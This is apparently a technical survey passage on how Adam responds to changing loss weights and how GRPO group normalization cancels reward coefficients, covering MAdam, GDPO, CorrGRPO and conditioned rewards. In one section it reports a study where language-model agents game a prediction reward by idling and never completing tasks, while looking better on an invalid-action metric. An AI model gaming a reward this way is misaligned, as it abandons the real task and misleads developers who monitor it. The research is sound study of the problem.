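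Jean and colleagues trained Transformers to translate English into French, using almost 40 million sentence pairs, and into German, using one million. They gave each language its own Adam optimizer and adjusted the learning rates based on validation results. German improved from 24.9 to 25.6 on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, and French stayed at 40.9. A fixed schedule that drew 75% of batches from French scored slightly higher on both. All the experiments used separate optimizers, so they don't test what a loss weight does under a shared one.

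In *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026) studied forecasting models, where loss weights can arise by accident. These models rescale each series to a standard size before predicting. If the training code converts predictions back to the original units before computing the squared error, a series with values ten times as large gets a hundred times the weight. The researchers surveyed 24 published models and found explicit statements of the loss's units for only 9.

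They trained a small Transformer with SGD on three sources of sine waves, whose sizes implied weights of about 1 : 10 : 100. The model learned the largest source fifty times faster than the smallest. When they computed the loss on rescaled values, the model learned all three at a similar pace. Matching the overall length of the gradient did not close the gap, which suggests that global clipping would not either. The analysis of shared parameters above implies that switching from SGD to Adam would probably not close it, because Adam rescales the summed gradient without changing the relative weights inside it.

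No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate this effect in a language model. One way to do so would be to train the same model on refusal and helpfulness losses with fixed weights, once with Adam and once with plain gradient descent. The same mathematics applies to language models, but the size of the effect depends on how much the objectives' gradients overlap and how the noise is spread across parameters, neither of which can be inferred from networks that label street scenes.

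## How Adam responds when loss weights change during training

A constant loss weight can cancel in Adam because it scales the averaged gradient m̂ and the divisor √v̂ equally. When the weight changes, the new weight dominates m̂ within a few dozen steps, but with the usual settings v̂ retains squared gradients from the old weight for thousands of steps. Until those fade, the size of Adam's steps depends on both weights.

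### Why weights change

Some developers plan changes to the loss weights in advance, for example by raising a penalty gradually so that the model learns its main task first. Others let an algorithm set the weights. Dynamic Weight Average bases them on how each loss has recently changed, while random loss weighting draws them at random. PaLoRA draws new weights at every training step so that a user can later choose any point along the Pareto front of a single trained network.

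In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed reward weights while training the language model Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly. They argue that fixed weights waste effort on objectives that have stopped improving. One of their methods uses gradients to estimate how much each objective contributes to overall improvement and shifts the weights accordingly. This method gave better Pareto fronts than three sets of fixed weights.

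Their other method multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which grows when the latest model extends the front. This leaves the ratio between the objectives unchanged. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, average accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% when the weights favored accuracy, but fell from 83.2% to 82.5% when the weights were equal.

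A controller changes a weight in response to the model's behavior. Suppose a developer wants some quantity c, such as the rate of harmful answers, to stay below a limit. A Lagrange multiplier λ can serve as the weight on c, with a small step size s:

λ ← max(0, λ + s(c − limit))

The multiplier rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once the model is within it. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) recommends this approach because training then finds the trade-off, so the developer doesn't have to choose it beforehand. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro's per-example multipliers work this way, and a KL coefficient with a target value can too.

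### A weight cut that wears off

Take a loss that has some parameters to itself, with a steady gradient of 1 and a weight that has been 1 for a long time. The developer now cuts the weight to 0.1 and leaves it there. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, Adam's averages t steps later are

m = 0.1 + 0.9·0.9ᵗ

v = 0.01 + 0.99·0.999ᵗ

and the step is η·m/√v. The table gives its size in units of η, along with two variations:

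| Steps after the change | Cut from 1 to 0.1, β₂ = 0.999 | Cut from 1 to 0.1, β₂ = 0.95 | Rise from 0.1 to 1, β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Once momentum settles, the step is about a tenth of its old size, as it would be under plain gradient descent. It then grows back as the old gradients decay out of v, reaching half its old size after about 3,500 steps, although the coefficient is still 0.1. Over the whole recovery, the parameter loses as much movement as it would in a pause of about 3,400 steps, so in a long run a permanent tenfold cut acts like a temporary pause. If a fine-tuning run ends 1,000 steps after the cut, almost none of this recovery will have happened, and the cut works roughly as the developer intended.

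Kim (2026), in *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam*, defines the memory length of v as 1/(1 − β₂). Some large language models use β₂ = 0.95, which gives a memory of only 20 steps. With this setting, the step never falls below 0.29 of its old size, and it recovers to half its old size after about 70 steps.

Shortening the memory does not make the cut more faithful, because the cut has a lasting effect on these parameters only through the old gradients in v. Elich and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which β₁ and β₂ are both zero and the shared backbone is frozen. Each step then depends only on the sign of the gradient, so every method of setting positive loss weights is equivalent to equal weighting. They note that changing weights do not fully cancel in ordinary Adam because of the gradient history. For example, if a loss's weight is drawn at random, uniformly between 0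 and 1, at each step, m averages 1/2 and √v settles near 0.58, so the parameters move at about 87% of full speed.

A developer who wants a lasting slowdown in such parameters can reduce their learning rate instead.

### Weights that rise, drift or spike

Raising a weight instead makes Adam's updates temporarily too large. If the weight in the example rises from 0.1 back to 1, the updates grow to 5.2 times their normal size after about 17 steps and are still 25% too large after 1,000. The final weight is the same as before the cut, so the extra movement comes entirely from the change in weight.

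*Adam on Local Time* (2024) studies such jumps in reinforcement learning, where gradient sizes can change abruptly. It proposes resetting Adam's step counter t to zero, so that the corrections for a new run apply again. This keeps the steps near their normal size after a large rise, but after a cut it would make them smaller still. In the example, the fiftieth step would be about 0.02 of its old size with the reset, compared with 0.11 without it. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) cites other reinforcement-learning studies that link mismatched memories to collapsing policies. Some found that bringing β₁ and β₂ closer together helped.

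When a weight drifts slowly, Adam responds to its relative rate of change. A theorem by Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026), in *Why β₁ = β₂ Is Dynamically Special in Adam*, gives the normalized step while a gradient keeps its sign:

sign(g)·(1 + (τ₂ − τ₁)δ) + remainder

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the memory times of m and v, about 9.5 and 1,000 steps at the usual settings, and δ is the relative change in the gradient's size per step. A changing weight adds its relative change per step to δ. If a schedule lowers a weight from 1 to 0.1 at a constant percentage rate over 10,000 steps, δ is about −0.00023. By direct calculation, Adam's steps are about 26% smaller than normal while the schedule runs, then return to full size. A weight that halves in fewer than about 1,400 steps falls faster than √v can decay, so the steps keep shrinking until the schedule ends.

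This lag is present even when the loss weights stay fixed, because gradients grow and shrink as a network learns. Fernández-Hernández and colleagues split Adam's updates into the theorem's three parts on a small network trained to recognize digits. The lag term made up 45% of the parts' total absolute size at β₂ = 0.999 and 27% at 0.99, and it disappeared when β₁ and β₂ were equal. They counted only parameters whose gradients had kept their sign for 1,000 steps, so the share could differ for other parameters.

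The effect of a brief spike in a weight can outlast the spike. Suppose the weight in the example jumps from 1 to 100 for a single batch, without gradient clipping. That batch raises v from 1 to about 11. Through momentum, the spike moves the parameter about as far as 30 normal steps would, but the larger v shrinks the steps that follow, reducing the parameter's movement by about 1,500 normal steps.

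Kim proves a related result for a one-dimensional problem with rare large gradients. After a starting period, Adam's expected progress per step toward the optimum is at most of order 1/√M, where M is the memory length. On the same problem, an update that uses only the sign of the current gradient covers most of the distance to the optimum in far fewer steps. Kim designed the problem to make the effect large, with large gradients that recur about as often as their influence on v fades. Large gradients in ordinary training may not follow that pattern.

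### Shared parameters and penalty controllers

When several losses share parameters, changing a loss's weight affects the ratio between their contributions much sooner than it affects the step size. Suppose a penalty has a steady gradient of 1 on some parameter, the main loss has a steady gradient of 0.1 in the same direction, and both have a weight of 1. The penalty contributes 0.91η to each step and the main loss contributes 0.09η. A developer then cuts the penalty's weight to 0.1 to give the main loss more influence.

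Within about 50 steps, the penalty's contribution shrinks until it nearly equals the main loss's, which is still 0.09η. The main loss's contribution then rises to 0.15η after 1,000 steps and 0.46η after 5,000, approaching 0.5η. Under plain gradient descent, it would stay the same.

Zhou and colleagues shorten the memory in m by setting β₁ between 0.1 and 0.9 at each step, with lower values when the combined gradient has turned sharply since the last step. That could speed up Adam's response in the first few dozen steps after a weight change, but it would not shorten the memory in v.

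When a controller adjusts the loss weights, the slow response of v delays the feedback loop. After the model meets its limit and the multiplier falls, the main objective is still slow to change the parameters that the penalty had dominated. When the multiplier rises quickly, the penalty can overshoot. These loops tend to oscillate even without Adam, as Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) discuss in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*. They explain why adding momentum to the multiplier's updates doesn't solve the problem, and propose a PI controller, which responds to the current violation as well as the accumulated total. They report that it reliably stabilizes the multipliers.

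When a controller adjusts the loss weights during training, Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, takes time to reflect each change. This delay should not change the final trade-off between the objectives if the feedback loop settles, because a preconditioner does not move the stationary points. Adam can, however, affect whether the loop settles and how quickly. There seem to be no experiments that isolate the effect of v on such a controller.

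### Liu and colleagues' proposition

Methods such as PaLoRA change the weights so often that v never settles on any one set. Liu and colleagues analyze this case in Proposition 1 of *MAdam*. They make two assumptions. One is stationarity: the gradient statistics and the distribution of weights stay stable long enough for v̂ to approximate an expected value. The other is independence: within Adam's memory, the weights are unrelated to the products of the objectives' gradients. For each parameter, then,

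v̂ ≈ Σᵢⱼ E[wᵢwⱼ] E[gᵢgⱼ]

The sum runs over all pairs of objectives, including each objective with itself. The current weights don't appear on the right, only their averages.

Suppose each step uses one of two losses at random, and their typical gradients on some parameter are 10 and 1. Then v̂ settles near (100 + 1)/2, so the divisor is about 7.1 whichever loss is active. Steps are about 1.4η on the first loss and 0.14η on the second. This ten-to-one ratio is the same as under gradient descent, so here the changing weights undo Adam's usual correction for the scale of a loss.

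Independence is plausible when a developer or a random draw sets the weights. Liu and colleagues argue that it also holds for loss balancing, because losses change more slowly than gradient noise. That argument is weaker, since these methods adjust a weight in response to the loss, and larger losses often have larger gradients. Stationarity fails for a single cut to a weight, as in the earlier example, where v̂ moves from one value to another.

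The proposition also concerns only the divisor. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a two-parameter problem in which Adam stalls near the old optimum after the loss weights change. But the momentum m soon reflects the new weights, and a stale positive divisor cannot create a new stationary point. If the weights stay fixed, v̂ will come to reflect them too. The stall therefore slows training rather than stopping it, though the delay can matter if the weights soon change again.

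### MAdam's remedy

MAdam keeps the gradient statistics separate from the weights and combines them only when it needs a divisor. At each step, it does the following for the shared parameters:

1. It draws two objectives at random and updates running averages of their squared gradients and of the product of the two: F̂ᵢⱼ ← β₂F̂ᵢⱼ + (1 − β₂)gᵢgⱼ.
2. It combines all the stored averages with the current weights: Ĉ = Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼF̂ᵢⱼ.
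3. It divides the weighted gradient by √Ĉ. Early in training it uses α√Ĉ + (1 − α) instead, with α rising from 0 to 1, because the first estimates are noisy.
4. It passes the result to ordinary Adam. The input now has a typical size of about 1, so Adam's own divisor stays near 1 and changes little.

In the shared-parameter example, Ĉ falls from 1.21 to 0.04 as soon as the developer cuts the penalty's weight. Once momentum settles, the penalty and the main loss each contribute about 0.5η, without the delay of several thousand steps. MAdam thus reaches the same balance as Adam, only sooner, and the weights still do not act as they do under gradient descent.

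The gradient statistics themselves can still be out of date. With seven objectives, the random draw updates any one cross-product on average in only 2 of every 49 steps, which extends its memory to about 24,500 steps.

### How well MAdam works

Liu and colleagues tested their own method on small networks, with three random seeds in most of the main comparisons. In MultiMNIST, a network has to recognize two overlapping digits, and in SARCOS it has to predict seven torques in a robot arm. IMTL is a balancing method designed to treat tasks equally. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a Pareto front dominates, so higher is better.

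| Test | Measure | Adam | MAdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMNIST, equal weights | Average accuracy | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| MultiMNIST, uncertainty weighting | Average accuracy | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| SARCOS, equal weights | Average error × 100 | 10.99 | 10.00 |
| Cityscapes, equal weights | Relative depth error | 124.1 | 123.2 |
| Cityscapes, IMTL | Relative depth error | 74.2 | 61.8 |
| MultiMNIST front, PaLoRA | Hypervolume | 0.902 | 0.918 |
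| SARCOS front, PaLoRA | Hypervolume | 431 | 442 |

Proposition 1 does not easily explain MAdam's gains with equal weights, because those weights never change. With constant weights, Ĉ estimates the same average squared gradient that Adam already tracks, so in theory MAdam and Adam should behave almost identically. Yet with equal weights, MAdam gained about one percentage point on MultiMNIST, about as much as it did with the methods that change their weights. Something else in MAdam must be helping, perhaps the gradual start or the order in which it normalizes and averages the gradients.

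An ablation on SARCOS with equal weights also suggests that the early steps matter. Without the gradual rise in α, the error was 11.74, worse than ordinary Adam's 10.99. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noisy early estimates. Adam's v may also contribute. The running averages start at zero, so the first inputs to Adam can be far too large, and their squares then stay in v. Leaving out the cross-products raised the error from 10.00 to 10.47, a small difference given that results without them varied by 0.70 between seeds.

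The Pareto-front experiments test the proposition more directly because their weights change throughout training. On MultiMNIST, MAdam with PaLoRA improved the accuracy of both digits at all eleven settings of the weights. With PaMaL, another method for learning a whole front, it improved both only at the middle settings. At one extreme, accuracy on the favored digit rose from 93.8% to 94.8%, while accuracy on the other fell from 77.4% to 72.9%. This trade-off is more lopsided, although the paper calls it more balanced. One would expect a more lopsided trade-off if the updates followed the current weights more closely.

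Elsewhere MAdam made little difference or did harm:

- On Cityscapes, it slightly worsened pixel labeling with IMTL (from 70.8 to 70.5 on a measure of overlap) and depth estimation with both PaMaL and PaLoRA.
- On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, it raised CAGrad's error in predicting age from 8.28 to 8.61, with a very large spread between seeds.
- On NYUv2, it worsened seven of nine measures with uncertainty weighting, though by small amounts. This is one of the methods whose changing weights MAdam should handle better.

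Each MAdam step took 12% to 19% longer on SARCOS. With CAGrad, MAdam needed a third fewer steps to reach the same validation error and about 20% less computation in total, although the ranges across seeds overlapped. For language models, memory may be a bigger constraint than computation. MAdam stores a separate average for every pair of objectives, including each objective paired with itself. With seven objectives, that adds 28 numbers per shared parameter, whereas Adam stores a total of two.

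## Reward weights under group normalization in reinforcement learning

Adam divides gradients by their recent size. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) applies a similar division earlier, to the rewards. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024, and many developers now use it to train reasoning models. Developers who use several rewards usually pass GRPO the weighted sum of the rewards. On some prompts, the division then gives a reward with a tiny coefficient as much influence as the main reward normally has.

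### From sampled answers to an advantage

For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers, often between 4 and 16, and a program or a reward model gives each answer a reward R. GRPO computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / (σ_R + ε)

The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with positive advantages and lowers it for those in answers with negative advantages, in proportion to the advantage. GRPO uses the group's average reward to estimate how well the model usually does on a prompt, so it doesn't need a second network for this.

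With two weighted rewards, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ and the advantage is

Aᵢ = [w₁(r₁ᵢ − r̄₁) + w₂(r₂ᵢ − r̄₂)] / (σ_R + ε)

Group normalization divides both rewards by the same standard deviation, σ_R, so within a group their multipliers stay in the ratio w₁ to w₂. But σ_R differs from prompt to prompt, so a reward's effective weight over a whole batch depends on which groups it varies in. Adam cannot undo this, because it cancels only the overall scale of the loss, not the differences in scale between prompts.

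### How a coefficient cancels

Suppose that all the answers in a group tie on the main reward r₁. Its term vanishes from the numerator, and σ_R shrinks to w₂σ₂, where σ₂ is the standard deviation of r₂. The advantage becomes

Aᵢ = w₂(r₂ᵢ − r̄₂) / (w₂σ₂ + ε) ≈ (r₂ᵢ − r̄₂) / σ₂

The coefficient w₂ cancels out of the advantage unless w₂σ₂ is close to ε. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and σ₂ = 0.5, a developer would have to set w₂ to about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to halve the advantage.

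For example, a safety reward might have a coefficient of 1 and a brevity reward a coefficient of 0.05, similar to the largest and smallest terms in SAFE-PRO. In a group of four answers, two are safe and two are not, and one of each kind is brief, so the totals are 1.05, 1.00, 0.05 and 0. After division by the group's standard deviation, brevity changes an answer's advantage by 0.10 and safety changes it by about 2. In a second group, all four answers are safe and two are brief, so the totals are 1.05, 1.05, 1.00 and 1.00. The brief answers now have an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, a gap of 2. Brevity therefore has twenty times as much effect in the second group as in the first, and about as much as safety had in the first.

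If the groups are split evenly between the two kinds, the average gap due to brevity is 1.05. Cutting the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.005 lowers that average only to 1.005.

Ties also become more common as the model gets better at the main task. If each answer is safe with probability p, independently of the others, a group of G answers ties with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. At p = 0.9, 66% of groups of four tie, compared with 19% of groups of sixteen. At p = 0.99, the figures are 96% and 85%. A secondary reward can therefore gain effective weight during a run even if its coefficient stays fixed.

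### Agents rewarded for predicting what they will see

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, proves that the cancellation occurs in groups where every attempt fails, and tests it on language-model agents.

Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has up to 50 steps to finish a household task. Success earned 10 points and failure earned 0. Before each step the model also predicted features of what it would observe next, such as its location, and a fixed rule scored the prediction with a number Φ between 0 and 1. The extra reward at step t was

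λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), with λ = 0.1

Over an episode these terms add up to λ(Φ at the end − Φ at the start), so they can change the total by at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success. An invalid action reduced the total by another 0.1.

The software standardized rewards per step instead of per episode, comparing each step's reward with those of all steps in the four attempts at a task, up to 200 values. The largest possible standardized value among n numbers is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for four numbers and about 14 for 200. Pooling the steps therefore allowed much stronger amplification than a group of four whole answers would.

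With the prediction reward, the 4B model's success rate rose to 34% at step 25, began to decline around step 45, and had fallen to zero by step 85. By then the model predicted its next observation perfectly but used all 50 steps of every episode without finishing the task. The 1.7B and 8B models ended the same way. When Wang replayed the collapsed 1.7B model, it visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. Only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17% for the healthy model, so a developer who monitored only invalid actions would have thought the collapsed model was better.

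The decline is self-reinforcing. When every attempt in a group fails, the prediction reward is one of the few things that still vary, and the normalization scales its differences up to full size. The model learns to stay where its predictions are safe, so it fails more often and produces more groups with no success. In a run with eight attempts per group, the share of such groups rose from just over half to all.

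Wang then lowered the coefficient:

| λ | Size of the largest advantages in all-fail groups | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | 9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.01 | 7.3 | 1.0% |

The proposition applies only when the spread of the prediction reward is much larger than both ε and the spread of the invalid-action penalty, so this result may not confirm it. An invalid-action rate of 17%, as in the healthy 1.7B model, gives the penalty a standard deviation of about 0.038. At λ = 0.01, the prediction reward is at most 0.01 at any step, so the condition probably failed for much of that run. Rare invalid actions alone could have produced advantages of the observed size, because at a rate of 2%, each one gets a standardized value of about −7.

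Wang acknowledges that the sweep cannot separate the two terms, since λ also drops out when the penalty dominates, and the runs did not record each term's share of the variance. The baseline runs provide better evidence. They had the same penalty and normalization but never collapsed, so the prediction reward must still have had some effect even at λ = 0.01.

Other runs changed one ingredient at a time. The success rates are averages over the last six checks during training of the 4B model, with a standard error of about 3.4 points:

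| Training run | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% |
| Random reward with the same variance | 23.4% |

Removing only the division kept the run from failing. With that change, the prediction reward had no measurable benefit, since the run without that reward did just as well. The random reward reduced success severely but not to zero, presumably because the model could not learn to earn it.

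Three other algorithms, PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++, did not collapse when trained with the same prediction reward, but GiGPO, which divides by the standard deviation within each group, did. REINFORCE++ also divides by a standard deviation, but it computes one for the whole batch, so every group is scaled by the same factor and the coefficients keep their proportions.

Timing also mattered. When Wang gradually lowered λ to zero, the decline began while λ was still about 0.068, and the model did not recover. A faster schedule that reached zero during the early period of improvement ended at 40.1%. Removing the division from a model that had already collapsed had no effect within 50 steps, because all its attempts failed and it had no successes to learn from.

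Scores in WebShop, a simulated online store, are continuous, so they rarely tie within a group. The prediction reward still cut success from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division brought it back to 59.4%. Evidently, success can collapse without exact ties if the main reward varies much less than the secondary one.

Wang worked alone but registered the predictions before the runs finished and reported the ones that failed. Most of the variants ran only once, at a quarter of the usual training budget, on one family of models with at most 8 billion parameters. The algebra holds for any model, but how quickly and completely the collapse happens may depend on how steps are pooled and on this particular reward, which a model can earn without doing anything useful.

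### Normalizing each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different consequence of the same formula. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn one point from each of two rewards. The advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the answers' totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. An answer that satisfies both criteria therefore gets no larger an advantage than an answer that satisfies one.

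Their method, GDPO, standardizes each reward within the group and only then applies the coefficients:

Aᵢ = w₁(r₁ᵢ − r̄₁)/σ₁ + w₂(r₂ᵢ − r̄₂)/σ₂

In the example, totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of ±1.41, while 0 and 1 still give ±0.71. A final step standardizes the advantages across the whole batch so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards.

The safety and brevity example shows what this does to a coefficient. The table gives the gap in advantage between a brief answer and a long one that are equally safe, before GDPO's batch step:

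| Formula and brevity coefficient | Group that differs in safety | Group that ties on safety |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| GRPO, 0.005 | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| GRPO without the division, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| GDPO, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GDPO, 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both alternatives keep the coefficient w₂ when a group ties on the main reward. Under GDPO, w₂ can still cancel if every group in a batch ties, because the batch normalization step then divides by a number proportional to w₂.

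Separate normalization also changes what the coefficient multiplies. Without division, a reward loses influence as the answers become alike, whereas GDPO expands even a tiny remaining difference to the size the coefficient allows. Wang tried a version of GDPO on the ALFWorld agents. The 4B model did not collapse, but in a final test on 140 games it solved 28% in one run and 32% in another, compared with 43% and 41% for the matching runs without a prediction reward. The prediction reward contributed less to the advantages than in the run without division (about 0.07 against 0.10) but did more harm. Wang's explanation is that standardization kept the reward's influence up after the real differences had faded.

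In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to continuous rewards for image captions. They prove that, with the other answers fixed, an answer's GRPO advantage depends on its rewards only through their sum. A caption that scores 0.8 for precision and 0.2 for coverage therefore gets the same advantage as one with the scores reversed. They report that normalizing each reward separately improved their captions.

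Their proposition describes a property of any weighted sum. A developer who gives precision and coverage equal weights has declared those two captions equally good, so an optimizer that treats them alike matches the developer's weights. By contrast, the weighted sum ranks answers with totals of 1 and 2 differently, and only the division makes their advantages equal.

Liu, Dong and colleagues found that GDPO did better than GRPO in most of their tests. On a tool-calling task with a 1.5B model, switching from GRPO to GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs.

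### When one reward is easier than the other

If cancellation were the only obstacle, GDPO should make coefficients work as developers expect. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested this with a 7B reasoning model that earned one point for a correct answer to a math problem and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. They fixed the weight on correctness at 1 and varied the weight on length. The table gives the share of answers over the limit on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, where the untrained model exceeded it 85.6% of the time:

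| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned reward | GDPO, conditioned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

With the ordinary length reward, halving the weight barely changed the number of violations under either method. Violations rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25, and the model still stayed within the limit more than 95% of the time.

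Normalization cannot be the main reason, because GDPO applies the weight after normalizing and shows much the same pattern. Liu, Dong and colleagues point instead to difficulty, since learning to write less is easier than learning to solve more competition problems. In a run with a smaller model, both methods earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 of 500 steps, and correctness dropped meanwhile. Once almost every answer earns the length reward, that reward's variance and gradient nearly vanish, so a lower weight mostly delays when the model meets the length limit.

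Cancellation may still have contributed under GRPO. When all sixteen sampled answers to a problem are wrong, only length varies, so its weight cancels out. But the violation rates are too close to zero for the sweep to show how much cancellation contributed.

The length weight seemed to affect accuracy a little. Under GRPO, AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% as the weight fell from 1.0 to 0.25, but average accuracy over five benchmarks changed by only one point and in no consistent direction.

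### Conditioned rewards

The last two columns of the table come from a conditioned reward, which counts brevity only if the answer is also correct. Under the ordinary sum with equal weights, a short wrong answer earns one point, the same as a long correct one. With conditioning, a wrong answer of any length earns nothing.

This prevents the coefficient from canceling when every answer in a group is wrong, because all the totals are now zero and the group has no effect on the reward part of the update. When every answer is correct, only length varies, so GRPO still scales the differences to the same size whatever the coefficient.

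The conditioned reward let the model write longer answers, and accuracy improved. With a weight of 1.0, AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO. Conditioning restricts the reward for brevity, but it also raises the value of correctness, which may explain part of the gain. With a length weight of w, a correct short answer now scores 1 + w points more than an incorrect one, instead of 1 point more.

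As the weight on the conditioned reward fell, length violations rose steadily under GRPO, from 29% to 51%. Under GDPO, they jumped from 12% to 32% at the first reduction and then hardly changed, so Liu, Dong and colleagues' description of a steady rise fits only the GRPO results. A developer who wanted a 20% violation rate under GDPO would have to search between weights of 1.0 and 0.75.

Developers can choose other conditions. Ye and colleagues reward fluent language only when a caption's length is within a set range relative to a reference caption. Without this condition, a model could pad its captions to cover more details or shorten them to avoid mistakes. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a quality score by a diversity score, so an unusual answer gets little reward unless it is also good. A product has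 no coefficient to tune, because multiplying either score by a constant only rescales the whole reward.

### Opposite results from removing the division

Removing the division by the standard deviation helped Wang's agents, but it hurt one of the models that Liu, Dong and colleagues trained to call software tools. This 1.5B model earned up to 1 point for correct format and between −3 and 3 points for the correctness of its tool calls. After training with ordinary GRPO, 76.3% of its outputs had the right format. Without the division, 0% did, averaged over five runs, while tool-call accuracy fell only from 30.2% to 29.3%.

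The difference in reward ranges may explain this result. A format error lowers the reward by 1 point, whereas the correctness score can vary by 6. When the answers in a group score about the same on correctness, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation amplifies the format reward, an effect that disappears without the division. In ALFWorld, the division similarly amplified a reward that was useless for the task. If this explanation is right, both results come from amplifying a smaller reward when the larger one barely varies. Whether that is good depends on whether the developer wanted the smaller reward to have more weight.

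A small reward should still teach the format slowly, but the trained model did worse than the untrained one, which got the format right 4.7% of the time. The reward's small size therefore doesn't explain everything. Perhaps something in the correctness reward worked against the format. A run with both rewards scaled to the same range would help test whether scale is the cause. If it is, the model should then learn the format without the division.

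Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, show how one large-scale reward can control the divisor. The variance of a sum of rewards is the sum of all their variances and covariances:

σ_R² = Σₗₘ Cov(rₗ, rₘ)

A constructed example, not drawn from a real training run, illustrates the arithmetic with a group of four answers and three rewards. The first two rewards are almost perfectly correlated and have small variances. The third is nearly unrelated to them and has a variance of 14.17, which is 91.1% of the total of 15.55. If all four answers tied on the third reward, the divisor would fall from 3.94 to 0.83, and the other two rewards would count almost five times as much. Even a near tie on the main reward can therefore change the balance considerably.

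CorrGRPO keeps the weighted sum in the numerator but replaces each covariance in the divisor with a correlation, which has no units. When only one reward varies, the divisor is 1, so it doesn't cancel that reward's coefficient. A reward with a larger scale still dominates the numerator, so the method does not correct poorly chosen scales.

It also has a weakness when two rewards conflict. The divisor is √(2 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the rewards. If they conflict perfectly within a group, ρ is −1 and only ε remains in the divisor, so any difference between the two coefficients produces a very large advantage. This could easily happen in small groups with yes-or-no rewards for helpfulness and safety.

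Hu and colleagues trained code-writing models with seven rewards, whose coefficients ranged from 0.05 for correct syntax to 0.60 for passing every test. For a 7B model, the average pass rate on four benchmarks was 51.5% with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. The untrained model scored 47.6%, so GRPO had no overall benefit. The comparison does not include a run that omits the division, so it is hard to know how much the correlations contribute.

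### The case for dividing

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way to choose step sizes. They consider a single reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)) if the model solves a prompt with probability p. In their simplified model, the curvature of the success rate is at most proportional to the variance, p(1 − p). The curvature is therefore small for prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves, so a larger step is safe, and dividing by the small standard deviation makes the step larger.

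Subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation provably gives a better bound on the speed of training than subtracting the mean alone, as long as the average standard deviation stays below 0.4. The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per prompt, and prompts whose gradients do not interfere with one another. In the accompanying experiments, the gradients were nearly independent at first but became less so as training went on.

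With a 1.5B model on school mathematics, dividing by each group's standard deviation led by about 3 percentage points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones after 300 steps, and the gap then narrowed. It also beat dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation, a method that did not harm Wang's agents. With a 7B model that could already solve most of its training problems, the final differences between methods were no larger than the variation between random seeds.

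A step size that differs between prompts changes the training objective as well as the speed. Dividing the gradient of p by √(p(1 − p)) gives the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p). With large groups, GRPO therefore raises the average of this function over the prompts instead of the average success rate. The function's slope is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.99, so a small gain on a nearly solved prompt counts about five times as much as the same gain on a half-solved one. When prompts compete, training can settle at a different balance between them, as it did when each quadratic loss had its own normalization.

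The defense also holds only if the standard deviation comes from the reward the developer wants to improve. When all answers in a group tie on correctness and differ only in brevity, a small standard deviation reflects the small coefficient on brevity, which is no reason to take a larger step on brevity relative to correctness in other groups.

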